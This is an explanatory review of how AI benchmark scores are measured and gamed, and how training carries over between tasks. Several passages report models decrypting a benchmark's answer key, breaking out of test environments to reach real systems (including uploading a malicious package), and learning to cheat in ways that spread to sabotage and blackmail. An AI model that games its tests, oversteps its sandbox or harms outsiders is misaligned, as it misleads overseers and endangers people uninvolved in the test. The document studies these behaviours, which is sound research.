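Counting the runs as failures gives no credit for tasks that Sol might have solved honestly, as Opus 4.8 usually could. Counting them as successes treats finding a hidden answer as equivalent to doing days of work. Excluding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

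### Telling a test from real use

A model is more likely to search for a test's answers if it recognises the test. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, matters even when no answers are available, because a model that behaves differently in tests gives poor evidence about how it will behave elsewhere.

Researchers can measure how well a model recognises tests by showing it records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asking how likely each is to be a test. Needham and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 records from 61 sources in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test record above a random one from ordinary use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a group of people.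 These scores show how well a model can recognise a test when asked, but it may never consider the question while doing a task.

Another method is to read a model's reasoning for unprompted remarks. Jain describes an agent that tried to reproduce a fault reported in 2019 and could not, because the test computer accidentally had a newer copy of the program. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed the fault and went looking for the repair.

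Counting how often a model says it is being tested misses the times it recognises a test without mentioning it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, a safety group, found GPT-5.6 Sol far less likely than GPT-5.5 to say it was being tested. Sol might be worse at recognising tests, or it might just mention them less. METR saw Sol reason a good deal about the test environment, which favours the second explanation. A more direct check is to change the clues that suggest a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

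### Claude Opus 4.6 and the BrowseComp answers

BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Agents need the web to answer them, so testers cannot seal agents off from it as Cursor did with the coding tasks. BrowseComp's designers instead published the answers in encrypted form.

In early 2026, Anthropic ran the test on Claude Opus 4.6. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) describes how the model detected that it was taking a test, worked out which one, and decrypted the answer key. Rogero reports that Anthropic documented two runs in which the model succeeded and sixteen in which it tried and failed.

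According to Anthropic's system card, Opus 4.6 initially scored 86.81 percent with several copies working together. A closer check then flagged 11 solutions that the model had reached in unintended ways. Most of these probably came from answers that had leaked onto ordinary web pages, since only two runs recovered the key. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions. The model got 8 of them right, which lowered its overall score to 86.57 percent.

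If nobody had checked, the published score would have been too high by three questions, or 0.24 points, and would still have been a nearly accurate measure of how well Opus 4.6 could find things on the web. The same behaviour could distort a later score much more. Because the key covers the whole test, a model that recovered it every time could score close to 100 percent without researching a single question. Testers could not tell that model from a superb researcher by the score alone. They can also learn about the sixteen failed attempts only from the records of what the agent did.

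### Whether finding the answers is itself an ability

In these runs, Opus 4.6 showed skill in search and programming. It identified an unnamed test, located the answers and wrote a program to decode them, which is harder than many of the questions and which few people could do unaided. But BrowseComp is meant to measure the ability to find scattered facts. Decoding an answer key is a different skill, and it wouldn't help most people with a research question because they have no answer key.

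The score would be a poor measure even of the skill the model used. One successful search for the key could supply all 1,266 answers, so an agent that found it could score as high as one that had solved 1,266 separate problems. Other shortcuts take much less skill. Copying a published repair may need only one lookup, but it earns the same mark as working out the repair from the code.

Looking things up is often the right way to work, and a programmer who ignored a published fix would waste time. Jain accepts this and says some tests should give agents broad access because using it is part of the job. The developers should then describe the result as performance with access to existing solutions. The sealed score is the better guide for new software, where no one has yet fixed the fault. Anyone who wants to know how well an agent gets around obstacles can test that directly, as cybersecurity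 tests do.

### Persistence outside the test

In a typical cybersecurity exercise, an agent has to break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An agent that keeps trying after its first ideas fail will score higher. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during such exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

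Anthropic identified a fourth incident in August and published a fuller assessment in September. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model needed an email address to register an account, and when it could not obtain the phone number that one email provider required, it found another provider with fewer requirements. Getting around these obstacles would have counted as resourcefulness in a sealed exercise, but on the open internet it harmed people who had nothing to do with the test.

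Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything around it was simulated. To test whether this belief explained its actions, Anthropic reran the model from points in the record with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model was more willing to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide what the model had done.

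In the same month, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests, according to Rogero. Blocking one source of answers had been enough to protect the coding scores, but these models got past the limits of their test environment.

Training on tests may have made the models so persistent, since training reinforces whatever earns reward and experiments have found that learned cheating can spread to other behaviour. But Anthropic's investigation did not establish this for its own incidents, and it found no single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Such reasoning appeared in some reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards, but did not become more common as training went on. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely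 harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that changes to its training environments explain the improvement.

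## When practice for a test carries over to other tasks

If training on tests did make models like Claude Mythos 5 so persistent, practice on narrow exercises gave them a habit that carried over to very different tasks. Useful abilities could carry over in the same way. A model that practises one kind of puzzle might also get better at mathematics, and its puzzle score would understate what it had learned.

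### Training with automatically checked answers

Most experiments on this question use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program marks the model's answers. A common version has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question. They differ because it chooses its words partly at random.
2. A program marks each final answer, for example 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
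3. The training software subtracts the group's average mark from each mark.
4. It then adjusts the model so that the wording of above-average answers becomes more likely and the wording of below-average answers less likely.

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets two right. The average mark is 0.25, and subtracting it from each mark gives 0.75 for a right answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every result is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The program checks only the final answer, so training strengthens whatever the right answers have in common, which could be sound reasoning, a shortcut or a style of writing.

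Higher scores on fresh puzzles of the same kind are weak evidence of transfer. A gain on tasks with different content and a different format is better evidence, especially if a control model with the same amount of training on something else gains less. Without a control, the gain might come mostly from reinforcement learning in general, not the puzzles. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), for example, models that practised on ordinary chat requests, with another model scoring their replies, improved at mathematics nearly as much as models that practised on maths problems.

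### Logic puzzles and competition mathematics

The best-known positive result uses puzzles about an island of knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one puzzle, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Oliver is a knight, his statement is true, so Zoey is a knave and her claim is false, as a knave's must be. If Oliver were a knave, his statement would be false, which would also make Zoey a knave, but her claim would be true, which is impossible for a knave. So Oliver is the knight and Zoey is the knave.

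In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a small, 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5 on fewer than 5,000 of these puzzles. The model gained 2 points for a fully correct answer, lost 1.5 for a wrong one, and gained or lost another point depending on whether it followed the required format. The researchers had to tighten the format rules several times because the model collected points by guessing repeatedly or by writing filler such as "thinking process here" in place of reasoning.

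The model's accuracy on the puzzles rose from 19 to 89 percent. It had practised on puzzles with three to seven islanders, yet it also solved 67 percent of those with eight, up from 1 percent. Its scores rose by 125 percent on the AIME and 38 percent on the AMC, two American mathematics competitions. These gains are relative, so the larger one may represent only a few extra problems. A model that goes from 4 to 9 right answers in 100, for example, has improved by 125 percent.

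Contest problems look nothing like puzzles about liars, so the result is better evidence of transfer than the eight-islander score. But Xie and colleagues compared the trained model only with the untrained one. The model's answers also grew from about 500 to 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) during training, so it might just have learned to work on problems for longer. The researchers doubt that length is the cause, because answers in another of their training runs grew longer without becoming more accurate.

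Other puzzles produce smaller gains. *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025) trained a separate model on each of seven kinds of puzzle and compared their mathematics scores with the original model's 44.51 percent. Training on nonograms, in which the solver fills in a grid from number clues, helped most, but raised the score only to 46.82 percent. Training on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives in which house, lowered it to 43.95 percent.

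### Training on games

Games are a harder test of transfer, because the model practises choosing moves and then has to answer written questions. *Play to Generalize* (2025) took a model that can read images and trained it on the arcade game Snake and on a task about rotating objects. Snake, which takes place on a flat grid, helped most with questions about algebraic expressions and coordinates, while the rotation task helped with angles and lengths. This suggests that the model learned specific skills that some maths questions also require.

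*SPIRAL* (2025) had a model play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against itself. Late in training, the model split problems into cases in 72 percent of its game reasoning and 71 percent of its maths reasoning. It calculated expected values in 78 percent of its game reasoning but only 28 percent of its maths reasoning, where they are less often useful. The similar rates for splitting into cases are consistent with transfer from the games to maths, but models also learn that method from ordinary mathematics texts.

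*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026), the strongest study of that year, includes the controls that *Logic-RL* lacked. The researchers trained three copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, using the same method and settings. They trained one copy on 100 games, one on 100 maths problems and one on 100 programming problems. The games included mazes, arcade games and survival games, all drawn as grids of text symbols.

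They then gave the models 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection that includes algebra, geometry and ARC-style puzzles, and let each model try every problem three times. The model trained on games got 63.5 percent right, compared with 62.3 percent for the one trained on maths, 59.0 percent for the one trained on code and 56.0 percent for the original. Practice on games therefore helped with other kinds of problem at least as much as practice on maths did. The games model's 1.2-point lead over the maths model is less certain, because each figure comes from a single training run and the maths model scored higher when the researchers allowed only short answers.

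The gain did not reach everything. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts before and after training on games.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | 56.0 | 63.5 |
| Mathematics competitions | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 9.6 | 7.2 |
| Part of SWE-bench Pro (harder repairs) | 8.0 | 8.9 |

The last three changes are small enough to be chance. Part of the Reasoning Gym gain may also come from finishing more answers within the length limit, which is a useful skill but not the same as reasoning better. The original model reached the limit in 22.6 percent of its answers there, and the trained model in only 6.5 percent.

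Transfer can also depend on which subject is practiced and which is tested. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models in four subjects, tested each in the other three, and calculated a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the results. This minimum rose in nine of the twelve cases. Practice in mathematics raised the minimum in every other subject, but practice in writing database queries lowered it in mathematics by 4 points.

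### When harder questions become easier

Tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, provide a clear example of practice failing to carry over. In the classic test, a girl puts a marble in a basket and leaves, someone moves it to a box, and the question is where she will look for it. Psychologists call this a first-order question because it concerns one person's belief. A fourth-order question is about what Ann thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks.

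In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained seven copies of Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of such questions, used separately and in every combination. Each set supplied 900 examples. The models improved greatly on the sets they had practised. On FANToM, which asks about false beliefs in conversations, accuracy rose from 27 percent to more than 90. But on OpenToM, a held-out test, the seven models scored between 56.9 and 61.8 percent, compared with 59.2 percent for the untrained model.

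The training did not carry over even to another question format. The model trained only on FANToM's yes-or-no questions scored 40.9 percent when it had to list the characters who knew a fact or could answer a question, while the untrained model scored 43 percent. If training had taught the model to keep track of who knew what, it should have been able to list those characters.

The third set, HiToM, gave the best sign of a shortcut. Its stories are built from templates, and each question has 15 possible answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by order.

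| Orders practised | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| First only | 75.0 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
| Fourth only | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
| First, second and third | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |

The model in the last row got 94.2 percent on fourth-order questions without practising them, but two results suggest that practice didn't teach the models to track beliefs. This model did better on fourth-order questions than on first-order ones, although a chain of four beliefs should be harder to track than one. And the model that practised only fourth-order questions became much worse at first-order ones, although the ability to follow four nested beliefs should include the ability to follow one.

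Sarangi and Salam suspect that the models exploited regularities in the templates that become more useful at higher orders. For instance, characters might leave a room one after another while someone keeps moving an object. A question that names more characters is then more likely to name one who left early, so an early location of the object would be a better guess for fourth-order questions than for first-order ones. The study did not identify the actual pattern, and it tested only one small model, so a larger model might learn something more general from the same questions.

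More practice on one task doesn't necessarily improve performance on others. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trained an agent on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place. Extending the training from 150 to 300 steps raised its gain on Sokoban from 35.7 to 68.4 points. Its success rate rose from 34.0 to 36.9 percent on online shopping tasks but fell from 20.0 to 17.5 percent on household tasks and from 13.0 to 9.7 percent on science tasks.

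### Better scores from random rewards

Even a real gain on a different test may not mean that training taught the model anything new. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, varying only what earned the reward. Before training, the model scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
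|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Chance, with odds of one in two | 21.4 points |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, yet they produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. Rewards for wrong answers also helped the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, but models from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families usually gained little from either kind of reward, and some got worse.

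Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math often writes its reasoning as a Python program, although it cannot run the program. It did this in 65 percent of its answers before training and in more than 90 percent afterwards, even with spurious rewards. Answers in this style were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for other answers. Training may therefore have brought out a method that the model already had.

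However, the change of style cannot explain the whole gain. If the success rate for each style had stayed the same, raising the share of Python-style answers to 90 percent would have lifted the score from 49.4 to 57.6 percent, and raising it to 100 percent would have lifted the score to only 60.9 percent. With random rewards, the score actually reached 70.8 percent, so the model must also have become more accurate in at least one of the two styles.

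Random rewards can favour a particular style by strengthening what the model already prefers. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* traces this effect to a safety limit in the training method, which restricts how much one update can change the probability of a word. If the limit is 20 percent of the word's current probability, a word at 2 percent can rise only to 2.4 percent before the limit applies, but a word at 90 percent can rise to 100 percent without reaching it.

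*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes two rival explanations. One is contamination. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of the problems, while a Llama model completed 3.8 percent. On a newer benchmark that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The other explanation is that strong models already get most answers right, so random rewards do them less harm. Its supporters calculate that the bias from the safety limit is too small to matter and report gains in models outside the Qwen family.

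Some later results complicate all three accounts. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of memorised problems in the newer Qwen3-8B, but not in Llama or OLMo. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained two versions of an OLMo 2 model, taken from different stages of its original training, on the same answers with the same random rewards. The outcomes differed, so they must depend on something in the model itself besides the quality of the answers it learns from.

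These findings weaken the evidence from *Logic-RL*, which also started from a Qwen2.5 model and tested it on contest problems from 2021 to 2024. The puzzles contained no contest mathematics, but training on them could have brought out methods or solutions that the model already knew. Training a second copy on the same puzzles with random rewards would help settle this, and the 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such controls. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu suggest a simpler check. The trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few worked examples or asked to reason step by step, since better prompts require no training.

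### How cheating spreads

Training can bring out bad habits as well as useful ones. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that learned to cheat on coding tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes how the researchers used reinforcement learning on tasks that a model could pass without solving the problem. After learning to cheat, the models also misbehaved in situations unrelated to code. They reasoned about harmful goals, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims.

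The most reliable remedy, called inoculation prompting, changed the instructions but not the rewards. During training, the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. The model still learned to cheat, but it did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with a different model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, as in ImpossibleBench, and gave it hints about how to cheat, for instance by stopping the program before the tests ran. They then put the trained models in situations where a model could blackmail someone to avoid being monitored, or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misbehaviour rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where the model never learned to. When the training instructions included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior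 in this case", models that cheated behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat.

A model's record of rewards therefore doesn't show what habit it has acquired, because cheating earned the same reward whether or not it was allowed. One plausible explanation is that a model already associates cheating with bad intentions, so rewarding forbidden cheating strengthens the whole association, while giving permission breaks the link. But teaching a model that cheating is harmless doesn't seem to be enough. Jose and Stastny trained some models on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as helpful to developers. When asked, these models gave answers that agreed with the documents, yet after learning to cheat they misbehaved more than the others. Inoculation prompting may not always work either, since another team repeated Anthropic's experiment and found no measurable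 benefit.

It is also uncertain how far the cheating spreads. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports an Anthropic experiment that trained a much larger model in 80 environments the company knew were open to cheating. The resulting model would take seriously harmful actions to please a grader or raise its score, including attacks on outside computers in simulated exercises. It appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader and no reward for misbehaving. It had apparently learned to pursue high scores by any means, which is narrower than general ill will but would be easy to miss in ordinary safety tests.

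### Conditions for transfer

Varying the training tasks is the best-supported way to make practice carry over to other tasks. *ReSyn* (2026) increased the number of different training environments while keeping the total number of examples the same, and scores on other reasoning tests rose substantially. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) found a similar benefit outside the Qwen family. A Llama model trained on 20,000 artificial problems of four kinds did better on mathematics than one trained on 25,000 real programming problems. In *LogicPuzzleRL*, training on a mixture of all seven puzzles worked better than training on any single puzzle, and in *Stratagem* (2026), training on several games gave the best results on six of nine benchmarks.

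Combining tasks may help more than adding separate ones. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) joined simple tasks into longer ones. Models that practised the simple tasks separately earned higher rewards in training, but their scores on other tests soon stopped rising. Models that practised the combined tasks kept improving. However, practising a variety of tasks does not always help. The theory-of-mind model that practised on all three sets scored 59.4 percent on the held-out test, practically the same as with no training.

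The type of training also affects whether skills carry over. In *Play to Generalize*, reinforcement learning on Snake improved a model's mathematics, while training it to copy example answers from the same game lowered its maths and geometry scores by 9.7 and 12.7 percent. Xie and colleagues also found that small changes to practised puzzles caused more trouble for a model trained to imitate its own correct solutions than for one trained with reinforcement learning. Copying may teach a model the wording of a solution, while a model that has to find its own answers can keep whatever method works. But Sarangi and Salam also used reinforcement learning, and their models still learned only a narrow skill.

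The random-reward experiments show that the starting model matters, but not which of its properties matter. Shao and colleagues found that smaller models were less likely to benefit from spurious rewards, and they suspect that larger models have more knowledge for training to bring out. If they are right, a strong starting model is important for improving existing skills, but that wouldn't show that it is better at gaining new ones.

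Researchers still disagree about whether this kind of training creates new abilities. One test is to give the original model many attempts at each problem. If it sometimes succeeds, training may only have made an existing ability more reliable. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) points out that most studies of puzzles and mathematics can't settle the question, because they either include maths problems in the training or count only single attempts on easier tests.

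Researchers can also only guess which tasks will help with which others. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) links transfer to the strategy a model learns, using artificial tasks designed to make that strategy visible. This fits the theory-of-mind failure, but nobody can yet predict which strategy a model will learn from a new set of puzzles. The models in *Logic-RL*, *GlyphBench* and the theory-of-mind study had between 4 and 7 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether the same conditions apply to the much larger models that lead the benchmarks today.

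## What a score says about general ability

Outsiders can't retrain most top-scoring models, so they can't directly test whether practice on one task makes those models better at another. They can check whether models that score well on one benchmark also score well on others, which is usually the case. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ranked models on a set of benchmarks and correlated the rankings for each pair. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

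Correlations between scores on different tests are the best argument for treating a score as evidence of general ability. If a coding score helps predict a maths score, the coding test must reflect something besides coding. Spearman made the same argument about people in 1904.

Part of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones, as Epoch AI acknowledges. GPT-2 XL, from 2019, will rank below Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, on almost any test. Suppose that scores on two benchmarks are unrelated among models of the same generation, with a standard deviation of 5 points on each, but that the newer generation averages 20 points higher on both. Pooling equal numbers of old and new models would give a correlation of 0.8, but that correlation wouldn't help someone choose between this year's models.

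### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis, the method behind g, looks for a small number of hidden quantities that could produce the correlations between tests. Suppose that many models take tests in maths, coding and science. Maths and coding scores correlate at 0.72, maths and science at 0.63, and coding and science at 0.56. If a single factor causes all the agreement, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings, meaning each test's own correlation with the factor. The square of the maths loading is then

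0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81

so the loading is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for coding and 0.7 for science. Squaring the loadings shows that the factor accounts for 81, 64 and 49 percent of the differences between models on the three tests.

Checking the single-factor explanation takes at least four tests, because three loadings can usually fit three correlations exactly. If a fourth test, of reading images, correlates at 0.54 with maths, its loading must be 0.6, so it should correlate at 0.48 with coding and 0.42 with science. If the actual correlations are very different, one factor is not enough.

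Even a perfect fit does not show what the factor is. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson raised this objection to Spearman's theory in 1916. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills, and the maths test draws on 81 of them, the coding test on 64 and the science test on 49, all picked at random. Any two tests will share some skills by chance, and on average the three correlations will be 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, as before. Yet this example contains no general ability, and a developer could raise the scores only by improving the separate skills.

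### Item response theory

Factor analysis often starts from total scores, while item response theory works question by question. "Item" is the psychologists' word for a question. A common version is

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

P(correct) is the chance that a model answers a question correctly. The model's ability is θ (theta), and b is the question's difficulty, meaning the ability at which that chance is 50 percent. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The table compares a weak model (θ = −1) with a strong one (θ = 1) on four invented questions.

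| Question | a | b | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0 | 27% | 73% |
| Separates models sharply | 3 | 0 | 5% | 95% |
| Hard | 1 | 2 | 5% | 27% |
| Stronger models do worse | −1 | 0 | 73% | 27% |

Software estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together from a record of which models got which questions right. The last question in the table may have a wrong answer key, since the strong model usually fails it. Jiang and colleagues suggest looking for questions like this, whose results correlate weakly, negatively or not at all with results on the rest of a benchmark.

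An ability estimate based on a few answers can predict a model's scores on many other tasks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 65 models to 109,564 questions. They chose 16 questions for each new model, basing each choice on the model's earlier answers. From those 16 answers, they predicted the model's scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points.

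This is strong evidence that different tests overlap, but the 112 tasks were not entirely new. Fifty-five other models had already answered their questions, so the researchers knew how hard each question was and which abilities it drew on. The method can predict how a new model will do on familiar tests, but not on a task that no model has tried, which is where people most want a measure of general ability.

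### How much one factor explains

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* estimates how much of the variation in benchmark scores a single number can capture. It uses principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis that finds the weighted sum of scores with the most variance. That sum captured about half of the variance in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks. All the main benchmarks had positive weights of similar size, so the sum was close to a simple average.

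That is slightly more than the roughly 40 percent that g explains in people, but the figures are not really comparable. Psychologists compare people of the same age, while Epoch AI's data include models from different years. Many models had also taken only some of the tests, so Epoch AI estimated their missing scores from those of similar models, which may make the data look more orderly than they are.

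Other studies report figures that sound much higher. In *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 5,000 models and found one factor that correlated at 0.94 with the total score on six benchmarks. This is compatible with Epoch AI's result, because a factor that explains 49 percent of the variance on each of six tests correlates at 0.92 with their total. Adding the tests together averages out whatever is specific to each one, so a factor can correlate highly with the total and still leave much of the variance on each test unexplained.

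The 5,000 models also provide less evidence than 5,000 independent models would. They came from a public leaderboard, and Krumdick and colleagues note that most of its entries are adaptations of a few base models. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) adds that scores on such leaderboards contain a lot of measurement noise.

Researchers disagree on the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found a single factor with another from the same year that found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) reports that one ability scale for all its benchmarks worked worse than a separate scale for each.

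### BenchMIRT

In September 2026, the nonprofit institute Ai2 released a tool for finding out which abilities a benchmark's questions depend on. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) uses a version of item response theory in which each model has several abilities and each question gives them different weights. With two abilities, the formula becomes

P(correct) = σ(a(k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ − b))

where k₁ and k₂ are the question's weights. Suppose that θ₁ is reasoning and θ₂ is safety, and that a question has weights of 0.9 and 0.1, with a = 1 and b = 0. A model with abilities of 2 in reasoning and 0 in safety has an 86 percent chance of success. If the two abilities are the other way round, the chance is 55 percent. A safety benchmark full of such questions would mostly reward reasoning.

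Ai2 analysed answers from 100 models to more than 34,000 questions in 16 benchmarks, without giving the software any information about what each benchmark was supposed to measure. Ai2 found two main dimensions, which it named general reasoning and safety. The same two appeared each time it repeated the analysis. The table shows how strongly models' scores on seven of the benchmarks correlate with each dimension.

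| Benchmark | Intended subject | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| GPQA | Advanced science | 0.81 | −0.12 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 0.70 | −0.41 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.85 | −0.06 |
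| WMDP | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

The direction of a statistical dimension is arbitrary, so the minus signs for HarmBench and XSTest probably mean only that safer models score lower on the safety scale.

MMLU-Pro scores correlate almost perfectly with general reasoning. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, also correlate strongly with general reasoning, at 0.85, but are practically unrelated to safety. One BBQ question is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. It tests for prejudice about age, but a model also has to keep track of who is who and answer from the evidence given. A model that reasons poorly can therefore score badly for bias without being especially biased.

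The WMDP result raises doubts about the name "general reasoning". WMDP tests knowledge of dangerous biology, chemistry and computer security, and gives higher scores to models that fail to supply it. The models highest on the reasoning dimension scored lowest on WMDP, so they tended to have the most of this knowledge. The dimension may well combine reasoning with knowledge, since larger models trained on more text usually have more of both. A correlation of 0.97 shows that MMLU-Pro measures much the same thing as the other tests on that dimension, but the software cannot identify what they measure.

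All 100 models in BenchMIRT came out by March 2025, so the results may not hold for models from late 2026. The dimensions also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Ten of the 16 were safety tests, which made a safety dimension likely, and a set with ten vision tests might have produced a vision dimension instead. BenchMIRT was right 79 percent of the time when predicting whether a model would answer a particular question correctly, compared with 70 percent for predictions from the model's average score on the benchmark. But the plain average was slightly better at ranking models on randomly chosen new questions.

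### Why scores could rise together without a general ability

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. This is much like Thomson's 100 unrelated skills, with a company paying to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

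*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way for developers to choose training text that suits many benchmarks at once. Software converts more than 14,000 benchmark examples and a sample of web documents into lists of numbers, which are similar for texts with similar content. It scores each document by how close it is to the examples, and a second program learns to apply this scoring to the whole collection. The developer then trains the model on the highest-scoring documents. Even these resemble the examples only moderately, so a search for copied questions would find little. A model trained this way could do better on many benchmarks at once, and its scores would add to the evidence for a common factor.

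Most models are also trained on much the same public web pages, and developers quickly adopt each other's techniques. If a new technique improves both maths and coding, the two scores will rise together across the industry, even if a different technique could have raised only one of them.

The variation that remains after removing the common factor gives a little support to the contingent view. In Epoch AI's data, the next largest pattern combined good scores on computer-use tasks with poor scores on vision and very hard mathematics. The models that fitted it best were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". The pattern was only borderline significant, but it matched what Anthropic was known to be working on. A similar split appeared in late 2026. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra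 led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index and set a record in mathematics, but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

ARC's designers present it as a test of fluid intelligence, but nobody has established that people who do well on it also do well on accepted tests of fluid intelligence, such as Raven's matrices. Chollet acknowledged in his 2019 paper that the test's validity had not been shown, and he called for large studies of people. The ARC Prize Foundation's later trials measured how many people could solve each task, not how their results compared with their scores on other tests. It would help to give the same people both ARC and a set of established tests. Even a high correlation in people would not show what a machine's score means, because machines may solve the puzzles in other ways.

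Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, go further and argue that evaluators should stop trying to measure intelligence. They report that models' ARC scores did not match their rankings on LMArena or their results on practical tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text. LMArena is a doubtful standard because its voters often reward style, but the practical tasks are a fairer comparison. Dhar and colleagues would instead measure generality, defined as a model's expected success across a range of tasks. They also want to know how success changes with difficulty, because two models can have the same average even if one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails some trivial ones.

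This avoids having to say what intelligence is, but evaluators still have to decide which tasks to include and how much each should count.

### Comparing scores with work outside the test

Cronbach and Meehl's rule for coached pupils was to look at their schoolwork. The equivalent for AI is to look at an outside criterion, a task that is not part of the test and that people want done for its own sake.

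GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 scored 92.5 and 89.2 percent on ARC-AGI-2. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked the same two models to invent a new method for training language models. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a recent method invented by people, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the paper about that method.

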